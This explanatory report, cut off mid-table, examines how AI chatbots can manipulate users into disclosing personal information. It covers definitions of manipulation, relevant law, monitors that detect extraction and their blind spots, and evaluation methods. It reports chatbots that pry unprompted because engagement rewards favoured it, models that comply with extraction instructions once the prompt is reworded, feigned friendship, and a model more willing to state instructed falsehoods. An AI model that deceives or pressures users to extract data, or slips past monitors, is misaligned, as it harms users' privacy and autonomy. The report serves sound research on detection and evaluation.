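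A norm of this kind specifies who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The clinic's agent meets the norm because patients expect to tell medical staff about alcohol, but the shop's bot doesn't, because the answer to its skin care question also goes to the advertising department.

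Researchers can find out what people expect by surveying them. They describe a situation, such as a professor telling the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent, and ask whether it is acceptable. Then they vary one element of the situation at a time.

Critics object that many norms are disputed, especially where technology is changing them. For example, it is unclear whose norms the companion app should follow when it asks about loneliness. Friends and therapists both ask about it, but under very different rules, and a company that sells subscriptions is neither a friend nor a therapist. Nissenbaum (2013), in *Contextual Integrity*, holds that the norms worth respecting are those that promote the purposes and values of the setting. That helps in medicine, where people broadly agree on the purpose, but they may not agree on what a companion app is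 for.

The theory also has trouble with the loan assistant. Lenders ordinarily ask about bankruptcy, and the answer goes where it usually does. We could add a norm that applicants must answer freely, but then we would need to know how much pressure applicants can be under and still answer freely.

### Openness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition suggests that an agent's technique is manipulative if it would stop working once the user was told what the agent is doing and why.

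The invented percentages in the herding experiments clearly fail this test, because a respondent who learned that the figures were made up would have no reason to follow them. The shop's bot also fails if the customer would have kept quiet had she known about the advertising. The nurse, however, can say "I put it that way because people find this embarrassing" and lose very little.

How much an agent should explain depends on what people can guess for themselves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also describe the psychology that makes them work. That would be excessive, because smokers can already guess roughly why the pictures are there. But a customer asked about face cream can't guess that the question is also meant to help sell prams. A line in the terms of service wouldn't fix this. *A Contextual Approach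 to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that such notices wrongly assume people can understand everything relevant when they agree.

Researchers could run this test as an experiment by explaining the technique to a random half of users. Some users might become more guarded just because the explanation mentions privacy, as sometimes happens with promises of confidentiality. For a fair comparison, the other half would need an equally long message that mentions privacy but not the technique.

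The main objection to the covert view is that some manipulation is obvious. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim. The loan assistant passes the openness test for the same reason. Some defenders of the covert view reply that a person who knowingly gives in to pressure has either been coerced or acted for a bad reason, and hasn't been manipulated. That reply only changes what we call the loan assistant's conduct, and a monitor would still have reason to flag it.

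Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of manipulation is the threat to people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would need evidence of any loss of autonomy. A monitor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it only needs to establish that an agent hid something important.

### Deliberation

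*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulation by language models, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion that gives people reasons they can consciously evaluate. Manipulation often avoids this scrutiny by working covertly or exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses. By this standard, asking becomes manipulation when the agent bypasses the user's thinking about whether to answer instead of informing it.

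The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why "bypass" is hard to define. If it means influencing people without any thought on their part, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly any real tactic counts as manipulation. But if it covers every influence that isn't a rational argument, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation. The nurse's reassurance would also count under this broader definition, because it works on the patient's embarrassment.

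A better version, which several philosophers have proposed in different forms, is that manipulation makes a person's deliberation worse. A patient has good reason to tell a nurse about drinking, but embarrassment makes it harder, so the nurse's remark probably improves the decision. The countdown clock makes the applicant decide before she has thought about it. The shop's customer can think as long as she likes, but she doesn't have the most important fact.

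Choosing the most effective wording for a question can be manipulative, even though every question needs some wording. The encyclopedia makes a similar point with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train on the way to a job interview. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

This version of the test gives the most sensible answers, but it is the hardest to apply. A monitor has to judge what reasons the person had for and against answering, and a transcript shows only some of them.

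### Where the tests disagree

| | Need | Context | Openness | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Loan assistant | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Companion app | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Research interviewer | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Shop's bot | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The interviewer fails the simple form of the need test and the shop passes, which is the reverse of what most people would want. The loan assistant also passes it, along with the context and openness tests. Only the deliberation test detects pressure that the lender applies openly.

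It is unclear whether the companion app manipulates the widower. If someone told him that the question keeps users coming back, he might be hurt and stop answering, or he might say that he knows and enjoys the conversation anyway. His evening chats could help him think about his loneliness or keep him from calling his daughter. A transcript of one evening wouldn't show how he would react or which effect the chats have.

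### Questions nobody ordered

The app's developer rewarded the model when people came back the next day. Suppose that 50 percent of users return after an ordinary chat and 60 percent return after confiding something. Training will tend to favor whatever gets people to confide, possibly including questions about loneliness. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, call this an incentive, meaning that the behavior increases the reward the system gets in training. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behavior, because training may never discover it. A model can also learn to manipulate by imitating the many examples in its training text.

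Whether the app manipulates the widower if nobody meant it to depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent. If it does, a machine without intentions can't manipulate anyone. The encyclopedia gives examples that make this requirement hard to accept even for people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts that seem designed to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend that. Another philosopher, Marcia Baron, argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

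Carroll and colleagues propose that a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. This definition doesn't require a mind like ours. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts to keep its influence. If the widower changes the subject and the app finds another way back to loneliness, night after night, that looks like more than chance. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise recommends considering intent to distinguish accidental manipulation from a systematic pattern.

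Whether a monitor flags a conversation shouldn't depend on intent, since the widower discloses the same things either way. Intent matters more for deciding who is responsible. A developer who has seen the pattern in the logs and leaves the training unchanged fits Baron's description of recklessness, even if the first such question surprised them.

### What the rules require

**EU data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires operators to collect personal data for specific purposes, limit it to what those purposes require, and use it later only in compatible ways. This resembles the need test, but it starts from the operator's stated purpose instead of the user's. If an operator relies on consent, the person must give it freely and specifically, knowing what it covers. Health data has extra protection, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this extends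 to data that reveals such facts indirectly. A shop that deduced a pregnancy from innocent questions would therefore face much the same restrictions as one that asked directly.

Lawmakers are revising the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition of personal data, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

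Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban on exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation also has a threshold of significant harm.

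The ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, although the word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required. Under the Act's preamble, the harm need not be intended either. The threshold of significant harm is probably a bigger obstacle to applying the ban in cases of extraction. One answer about bankruptcy or pregnancy may do no provable damage, so data protection law is likely to matter more in most of these cases.

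The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It left the manipulation ban in place and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans cover systems built to produce such material, and also systems for which it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. A similar standard would suit the companion app because it would make the developer responsible for a foreseeable pattern of questioning that nobody ordered.

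The manipulation ban has applied since February 2025. As of April 2026 there were no reports of formal enforcement under any of the Article 5 bans, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California requires operators to say so when a reasonable person could be misled, and to give reminders to users they know are minors. Neither law requires the operator to tell the widower why the companion keeps asking about loneliness, and neither sets a general limit on the personal questions a companion can ask. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered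 seven companies to explain, among other things, how they use personal information from companion chats.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research's code requires members to tell people enough about a study for them to make a free and informed decision about taking part. Members mustn't mislead participants unnecessarily or use a survey as cover for selling or fundraising. The international market research code, from the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR, also limits personal data to what is relevant to the research. The codes allow forgiving wording and leave some room for experiments that temporarily hide their purpose. They bind only people who accept them, and a shop whose bot asks survey-like questions hasn't done so.

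### A working definition

The tests disagree partly because some concern what the agent is trying to get and others how it gets it, so it helps to consider these separately.

Extraction can still mean asking for more than the person's own purpose requires, with two refinements. Each use of an answer counts separately, and a purpose counts as the person's own if they have knowingly adopted it, as research volunteers do.

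Questioning is manipulative when it gets an answer by hiding or misstating something that would matter to the person's decision, or by applying pressure that makes them less able to decide well.

On these definitions, the clinic and the research interviewer neither extract nor manipulate, and the shop's bot does both. The loan assistant manipulates the applicant to get a fact that the loan requires. An agent can also extract without manipulating. For example, a bot that sells bus passes might ask for the buyer's religion, say that it will sell the answer to advertisers, and accept a refusal.

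Some cases remain unclear. The companion app is one, at least until someone studies how its questions affect people over months. Repeated requests become pressure somewhere between the second and the fifth, but no particular number marks the change. A personal story that the agent made up may or may not mislead a user who knows that a machine has no past. An agent that asks about someone's commute to infer where they live fits both definitions, but the question will look like small talk to a monitor who doesn't know what the operator does with the answers.

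The definitions also don't settle whether manipulation is always wrong. Suppose a user says they have taken an overdose and refuses help, and a chatbot gets their address by pretending to need it for a delivery. That is manipulation, because the user would have withheld the address if they had known the real reason for the request. The encyclopedia describes a common view that manipulation is presumptively wrong but that other considerations can outweigh this presumption, and saving a life is a strong candidate. A monitor could still flag the conversation and let a person decide whether the deception was justified.

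## How a monitor could detect extraction

A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's conversations to flag harmful conduct. It usually has only the transcript, so it can't look up why the operator wants an answer or who will get it. It has to judge from the conversation whether the agent is asking for more than the user's purpose requires, and whether the agent is using deception or pressure to get answers.

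### Why a filter for personal data is not enough

The simplest monitor would search the user's messages for personal data. Suppose it finds the sentence "I'm 59 and I have epilepsy" in two conversations. One user volunteered this when asking whether it was safe to drive. The other was answering a résumé agent that had just asked for their age and any health problems. Only the second conversation looks like extraction, but the monitor would treat both the same because it doesn't examine what the agent asked or why.

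A filter also misses some of what people disclose. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) collected 166 messages in which chatbot users revealed something about themselves. In some of them, a program that looks for names, email addresses, companies and locations could find nothing. Someone who writes that their husband doesn't know they lost their job has disclosed a lot without naming anybody.

Context can help a monitor detect extraction, but it can also mislead. Zhan and colleagues point out that a sympathetic agent can make a disclosure seem appropriate, since people do confide in whoever comforts them. A monitor can't rely on user complaints either, since nobody in the 502-person trial reported discomfort with the sympathetic chatbot.

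A monitor could instead check whether the agent's questions are relevant to the user's request. For example, it could show a second language model only the request, have that model list the facts needed to fulfill it, and compare the agent's questions with the list. For a résumé, the list would include past jobs, dates and skills, so a question about epilepsy would stand out. This works less well when the purpose is vague, as with a companion app, or when the agent has a good reason to ask about something the second model left off the list.

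### Signs in the conversation

The survey experiments and chatbot trials suggest six signs, all of which also occur in honest conversations:

| Sign | What the monitor has to read | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several personal questions in one turn | One turn | The agent is filling in a form, or its model tends to ask several things at once |
| Sympathy or a confidence just before a request | One turn | The user is upset, and the agent needs to know more in order to help |
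| A claim about what other people disclose | One turn | The claim is true and puts an embarrassed user at ease |
| A question unrelated to the user's task | The conversation so far | The agent has a reason the user hasn't thought of, such as a drug that interacts with alcohol |
| Questions that become more intrusive | The whole conversation | Doctors and survey interviewers also start with easy questions |
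| Return to a question the user refused | The whole conversation, or several sessions | The agent can't safely continue without the answer, or has no record of the refusal |

Signs in a single turn are easy to check but are weak evidence of extraction. A good nurse could also say, "That sounds hard. Have you been drinking more?" Claims about other people are more useful evidence when the monitor can compare conversations. If an agent tells one user that 90 percent of people share their income and tells the next user 70 percent, it is probably making the figures up.

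Other signs take longer to appear. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) notes that social engineering, in which someone tricks a person into giving up information, money or access, often builds up over a long exchange instead of opening with the sensitive request. Friendly conversations also grow more personal, but increasingly intrusive questions are more suspicious when the user hasn't changed the topic, such as when a job seeker is still asking about fonts and the agent has moved from job titles to debts.

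Asking again after a user has refused to answer is probably the strongest sign of extraction, because the user has already made their wishes clear. Pressing for more detail is a milder form. In the 502-person trial, the direct chatbot sometimes asked "Where do you live?" and followed up with "Which specific city or area?" If a user declines to give their income in March and the agent asks again in May, a monitor needs both conversations to detect the repetition.

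A monitor can combine signs of extraction, but it shouldn't count each one as separate evidence. A warm, talkative agent may offer sympathy, ask several questions at once and drift into personal subjects simply because of its model's conversational style.

### Detectors of social engineering

The closest existing tools look for social engineering in chats between two people. In *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, Ai, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,400 conversations in which a recruiter, journalist or academic contacts someone on LinkedIn. The prompts gave the sender either a malicious or a harmless reason to ask for information, so a detector had to notice a request and judge its purpose. People found this difficult too. Three annotators' agreement on which conversations were malicious was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

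The team's detector, ConvoSentinel, works in three steps:

1. A small model flags each message that asks for sensitive information.
2. A second model judges the flagged message along with the few messages before it, using similar examples from a database.
3. A third model reads the whole conversation together with these findings and decides whether it is malicious.

The detector's first step, noticing requests, scored 0.89 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two kinds of case, such as malicious and harmless. Judging a request's purpose was apparently harder, and the final decision scored 0.80, barely better than the 0.78 of GPT-4 given two examples. The detector was already useful after five messages, when it scored 0.74.

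Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, simulated another 1,350 conversations. Their detector, SE-OmniGuard, classified 81 percent correctly, compared with 68 percent for ConvoSentinel. Failed attacks were easier to detect because the attacker often kept repeating open requests. Attacks that had built trust but not yet obtained the information were harder to detect. This supports treating repeated requests as a strong sign of extraction, but it suggests that a monitor will have trouble recognizing a sympathetic agent early.

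How much of the conversation a detector reads matters a great deal. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a program that keeps a running summary of a conversation and checks it more often as the threat seems to grow. They tested it on 128 scams of eight types, 150 harmless conversations, and 83 real romance frauds with a median length of 469 messages. They also tested programs that read more or less of each conversation:

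| What the program reads | Scams caught | Romance frauds caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 25.0% | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| The last six messages | 60.9% | 48.2% | 0% |
| The full transcript at once | 96.9% | 97.6% | 1.3% |
| A running summary and new messages | 98.4% | 100% | 2.7% |

The program with the summary took a median of six messages to flag a romance fraud. The set contained no honest romances, so we can't tell whether the program would have flagged those just as quickly.

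The false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent also averages over two very different groups of conversations. Adnan and colleagues attribute all four false alarms to the 15 harmless examples they had written to resemble scams, so the rate was about 27 percent for those and zero for the 135 ordinary dialogues. In a separate test with 76 harmless conversations that began the way scams do, the rate was 6.6 percent. Two of the ten chats that began with a wrong number set off an alarm, but none of those with recruiters or customer support did. An average rate is therefore a poor predictor of how a detector will treat a particular kind of harmless conversation.

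A useful warning also has to come before the person answers. Many detectors read only finished conversations, including those tested on 3,201 simulated scam chats in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026). *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) instead showed five language models 300 simulated conversations about renting a home, a few messages at a time. At each point, the model could let the renter continue, advise them to verify something, warn them or tell them to stop.

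Claude Sonnet 4.6 stepped in before the request for documents and payment in 96.3 percent of the scams, and it stepped in during only 1.7 percent of the honest conversations. Two small models did much worse. Qwen2.5-7B never stepped in, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 24 percent of the scams and 32 percent of the honest conversations, which is worse than chance. Llama also stepped in almost twice as often when a scam used conventional warning signs, such as urgent language, as when the wording was neutral, so it was partly reacting to tone. All five models tested are now out of date, but the gap between them shows that how well a monitor works depends heavily on which model it uses.

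These detectors mostly look for a stranger who lies about who they are or wants money. An extracting chatbot is a service the user chose, and it may be honest about its name and give good advice. The scores are evidence that a program can recognize a harmful pattern in a conversation, but they can't be used to estimate how many extracting agents it would catch.

### Warnings for the user

Other tools try to warn users as they type. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) had people use a simulated ChatGPT with and without a panel that intercepted their messages, highlighted sensitive details and offered ways to protect them. The panel made people more aware of their privacy and encouraged them to protect it. Such warnings are appealing partly because they come while people are deciding what to type. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating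 User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) argues that what people learn from separate privacy lessons may not carry over to that moment.

According to *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (University at Buffalo, 2026), researchers at the university collected nearly 250,000 real chatbot queries and labeled more than 150,000 private phrases in them. They used this data to train small models that can run on a personal device, and these detected privacy risks better than much larger general models in the cloud. The work is preliminary and aims to warn people before they send a message.

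Such tools can catch accidental disclosures, but like a filter, they examine only the user's message. A patient who tells a clinic's agent about having epilepsy could get the same warning as a job seeker who tells a résumé agent. After enough unnecessary warnings, both may start to ignore them. Telling the job seeker that a résumé doesn't need this information would be more helpful, but the tool would also have to read the agent's questions to do that.

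### When most flags are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if extraction is rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves extraction, and that a monitor flags 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the honest ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting conversations (100) | 95 | 5 |
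| Honest conversations (99,900) | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Fewer than 5 percent of the flags are correct, so someone reading every flagged conversation would find about 21 false alarms for each real case.

Judging an agent across many conversations seems better than judging each conversation alone, because an extracting agent follows the same instructions with everyone. In 50 conversations, we would expect 1 flag for an honest agent and about 47 for an extracting one. The monitor could report only agents with at least 10 flags. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent's chance of reaching 10 would be about 1 in 20 million.

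False alarms on the same agent's conversations aren't independent. Suppose a clinic's intake bot asks every new patient about alcohol, medicines and mental health, several questions at a time. If the monitor mistakes one of these conversations for extraction, it will probably mistake nearly all of them. An average false-alarm rate of 2 percent could mean that the monitor always flags one honest agent in 50 and never flags the other 49. If the intake bot were the one it flags, all 50 of 50 conversations would be flagged, more than for the agent that really is extracting.

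In that worst case, judging agents instead of individual conversations doesn't make the flags more accurate. The 100,000 conversations might come from 2,000 agents with 50 conversations each, with 2 of those agents extracting disclosures. The monitor would flag about 42 agents, and 40 of those would be honest. But a person can review 42 agents much more easily than 2,093 conversations, and can ask each agent's operator for the system prompt and the reasons for asking sensitive questions.

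Errors clustered in the housing experiment, where the conversations came in 20 groups, each built around one rental. GPT-4o wrongly stepped in during 20 percent of the 60 honest conversations. If those errors were independent, the true rate would plausibly lie between about 10 and 30 percent. Xu and colleagues accounted for the grouping and got a range of 5 to 40 percent.

A monitor's operator should test it on honest agents of each kind, and compare a clinic's intake bot with those of other clinics. It also helps to check which question triggered each flag. If 50 flags all concern the same question about alcohol, they repeat a single judgment, which a person needs to check only once.

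### Slow collection

An agent can learn a lot about someone over many sessions without asking a suspicious number of questions. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users who each had 80 sessions with a support agent. In one of two versions, the agent could consult summaries of earlier sessions. After every fifth session, a language model read the accumulated summaries and guessed 24 facts about the user, such as age, income and disability.

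By the later sessions, the model guessed more facts correctly when the agent had a memory, and the gap generally kept growing. Yet the agent with a memory asked fewer open questions:

| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's replies with an open question about a personal fact | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Agent's replies that bring up a fact from an earlier session | 38.1% | 0% |
| User's messages that state a personal fact, after the opening message | 18.5% | 12.1% |

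The agent with a memory tended to take earlier information for granted. If a user had once mentioned changing shifts, it might refer to the shifts in a later session, and the user would confirm this and add a detail. A monitor that counted questions would have rated this agent as the less inquisitive one. A monitor that checked only early sessions could have made the same mistake, because with some of the four models this agent revealed less at first, in one case for up to about half of the 80 sessions.

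The agent's own remarks seem to have caused much of the effect. When the researchers removed the agent's references to personal facts, the number of facts the model newly inferred over ten sessions fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000. Refusals could also be revealing. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than insured ones, and a refusal made the model more likely to guess that the user was uninsured.

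Simulated users may confirm things more readily than people do. But in a pilot with eight people, the model also inferred more new facts about each of them when the agent's memory was on.

Nobody had told this agent to collect anything, so its conduct wasn't extraction. But an operator that did want the information would end up with a similar record, and a monitor reading the transcripts might not be able to tell the two cases apart. To notice slow collection, the monitor has to follow the same user across sessions and look for remarks that presuppose a personal fact, as well as for questions.

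### What monitoring costs

Following a user across sessions creates its own privacy problem, because a monitor that keeps a summary of everything the person has said holds the same kind of record that Kaneko and colleagues found so revealing. Storing only the agent's questions could reduce the risk but wouldn't remove it, because an agent often repeats what the user said, as in "How have you been sleeping since the divorce?"

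Some detectors need even more information. SE-OmniGuard relies on already having the user's personality, which in practice somebody would have to collect or infer first. Adnan and colleagues instead chose models that an organization can run on its own computers, noting that scam conversations contain family details, finances and emotional confidences, and that an outside provider can change its data retention rules at any time.

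A monitor on the user's phone could keep the whole conversation there, but it would have only one person's chats, too few to evaluate an agent across 50 conversations with different people. Each phone could instead report only whether it had flagged the agent, disguised with Warner's randomized response. Suppose each phone reports the truth 70 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the detection rates used above, 50 phones would send about 15 positive reports on an honest agent and 34 on an extracting one. The two agents would still be easy to tell apart, but no single report would reveal for certain what had happened in anyone's conversation.

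Privacy also limits the research. Zhan and colleagues had participants' consent to share anonymized conversations but decided against publishing them, because a career history with dates could identify someone even with names and addresses removed. Partly for such reasons, researchers often train and test detectors on simulated conversations, which may not resemble real ones.

False alarms can also do harm. If a platform suspends every agent its monitor flags, clinics and researchers will learn to avoid sensitive questions, including ones patients need to be asked. An intake bot that stops asking about alcohol is less likely to be flagged, but it leaves the doctor to prescribe without knowing how much the patient drinks. Platforms should therefore review a flagged agent before penalizing it.

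Zhan and colleagues recommend that platforms offering chatbots from many developers audit those chatbots. An auditor who can read the system prompt and see where the answers go could quickly clear an honest intake bot. The companion app that asks a widower about loneliness would be harder to judge, because its system prompt may not mention loneliness.

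## How to measure manipulative questioning in an AI model

Before releasing a companion app, a developer could run a few hundred test conversations and count how often the model asks people whether they are lonely, rather than wait for a monitor to flag real conversations. This is a behavior evaluation, researchers' term for a planned test of what a model does in given situations.

### Three questions that need different tests

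Asking whether a model manipulates people into disclosing things runs three questions together:

| | What the system prompt says | Who can play the user | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model extract unasked? | Do an ordinary task | A person or another model | Questions the task doesn't need |
| Does it obey an operator who wants extraction? | Collect certain facts | A person or another model | Refusals, and questions that follow the instruction |
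| Do its questions change what people reveal? | Either | Only people | True disclosures, compared with a control agent |

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might never pry on its own but start as soon as an operator tells it to. Or it might pry constantly but so clumsily that people tell it nothing.

Tests of whether a model will obey instructions to extract personal information also need more than one wording of the instruction. The three models in Zhan and colleagues' 502-person trial all declined when told directly to ask users for personal information, but complied after the researchers rewrote the system prompt. An evaluation that used only the direct instruction would have passed all three.

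### What current tests of manipulation count

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 chatbot models, all now old, for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. Its 660 prompts were meant to provoke six kinds of conduct, such as flattering the user, favoring the developer's own products, and feigning friendship to keep the user coming back. Each model answered each prompt once, and three language models judged the responses. On average, 48 percent of responses showed the dark pattern being tested, ranging from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

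The prompts were designed to provoke bad conduct, so 48 percent is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. More important here, none of the six categories covers asking for personal information. The closest category is feigned friendship, which appeared in 77 percent of responses to the prompts meant to elicit it. Someone might well confide in a chatbot that claims to be a friend, but DarkBench stops after one response, so it can't show whether the chatbot would ask for more or return to a question the user has refused to answer.

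*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports a much larger test with people, in which Google DeepMind ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice with the model, which was secretly arguing for one of the funds, and divided the money again. Later they could stake a real bonus on their decision. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with some participants and gave it only the hidden goal with others. A control group read cards that also favored one side.

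In the studies on public policy, a judge model looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of the tested model's replies when that model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal. Yet the two groups of participants did not differ significantly in how often they changed their views, signed a petition or gave money. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effects on people.

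The study doesn't measure disclosure, and none of its eight tactics is a question asked to obtain information. The model was also always given a hidden goal, so the study can't show what it does without one. The design would still adapt well to manipulative questioning, and King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run such studies.

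Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, lists harmful manipulation under misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, dates the current version to April 2026. The misuse category fits an operator who instructs a chatbot to extract sensitive disclosures, but not a companion app that learned to ask about loneliness because those questions brought users back.

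Other tests don't use human participants. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* scores whether models try to persuade someone of something harmful, regardless of whether they would succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a test of the ability to run influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and because its targets were simulated.

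The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to say things it knew were false, when it judged the falsehood to be low in harm. It might judge an invented figure for how many other users have shared their income to be low in harm too. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to do.

### Tests of whether a model keeps secrets

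Most privacy benchmarks test how well a model protects secrets rather than whether it extracts them. For *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 48 people and gave each a personal assistant with access to their messages, purchases and private chats. Some of these documents contained secrets, each with a list of people allowed to know it. A second model then questioned the assistant for up to ten rounds, sometimes posing as someone who wasn't on the list. The assistants revealed the secret to these unlisted people in 15.80 percent of conversations, or 5.12 percent when their system prompt told them to protect secrets.

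This setup tests the model being questioned. The questioner does roughly what an extracting chatbot does, but it gets no score. Evaluators could instead keep the assistant fixed and compare questioners, but they would learn only which model is best at getting secrets out of a program. Direct and indirect questions worked almost equally well on the assistants (16.31 and 15.28 percent), whereas people in the 502-person trial reacted very differently to blunt and sympathetic chatbots.

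*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to group chats. It uses 562 generated workplace conversations in which an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes about that person's health, family or immigration status. A colleague asks a practical question, such as whether the employee can travel, and a judge checks whether the reply reveals the private reason. Six of the seven models leaked more in the group than when replying to one colleague. The rate rose from 9.88 to 23.46 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14.22 to 26.71 percent for GPT-5.5.

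Both benchmarks measure how well a model guards information it already has, so a model could score perfectly on both and still press every user for their salary. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also counted how often assistants withheld a secret from someone entitled to know it, which happened in about 36 percent of conversations without the protective prompt. A test of questioning should similarly count necessary questions that the model fails to ask, so that a clinic's bot can't get the best score by never asking patients about alcohol.

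*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that drafted replies for people who wanted to keep a fact private. When the drafts replaced that fact with something vaguer, an adversary's rate of exact guesses rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points after two ordinary follow-up questions, an increase that a test misses if it stops after one message.

### What survey methods add

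Akbulut and colleagues found that people who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the model's position. The appeals may have backfired, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, but a split-ballot experiment could. Evaluators would take a question the model had asked, such as "Plenty of people drink more after a layoff. How much do you drink in the evening?", and randomly assign people to receive either the full wording or only the second sentence. This loses the back-and-forth of a conversation, but it measures the effect of the first sentence.

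Trained readers could judge which questions are manipulative. For each question, they could record what fact it asks for, whether the task needs that fact, whether the user has already declined, and whether the agent hid something important or applied pressure. The readers should not know which agent asked the question, and they should judge it before seeing the answer, since a painful confession could make an innocent question look sinister.

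In the 502-person trial, one researcher coded all the conversations and another checked 60 of them, with an agreement of 0.84 on Cohen's kappa. They were coding fairly visible behavior, such as whether the chatbot asked for personal data. Coders will probably agree less about whether a chatbot pressured someone.

Zhan and colleagues could check fewer than half of the people they sampled against Prolific's records. It is better to build the test around facts that the records contain.

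The control for an extracting chatbot should be another agent that does the same task equally well. Akbulut and colleagues compared a conversation with a set of cards. They suggest that the model may have done so well in finance partly because a conversation let people explore the details, which has nothing to do with manipulation. A web form is a weak control for the same reason.

It would be better to compare the model with two control agents than with one. A task-only agent would ask only for what the task needs, and a plain-asking agent would also ask for the extra facts, once each and in neutral words. The difference in disclosure between these two agents shows how much people reveal simply because somebody asks, and the difference between the plain-asking agent and the model under test shows how much the model's technique adds.

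### Counting true disclosures

These comparisons need a common measure. A simple one is

E = Σ wᵢ(tᵢ − cᵢ)

where wᵢ is the sensitivity of fact i, tᵢ is the share of people who truthfully disclosed it to the tested agent, and cᵢ is the share who truthfully disclosed it to the control. Facts that the task requires mostly cancel out, because both agents obtain them. Here is an invented example:

| Fact | Weight | Control | Tested agent | Weighted difference |
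|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 80% | 85% | 0.05 |
| Last salary | 3 | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| A criminal conviction | 5 | 2% | 6% | 0.20 |

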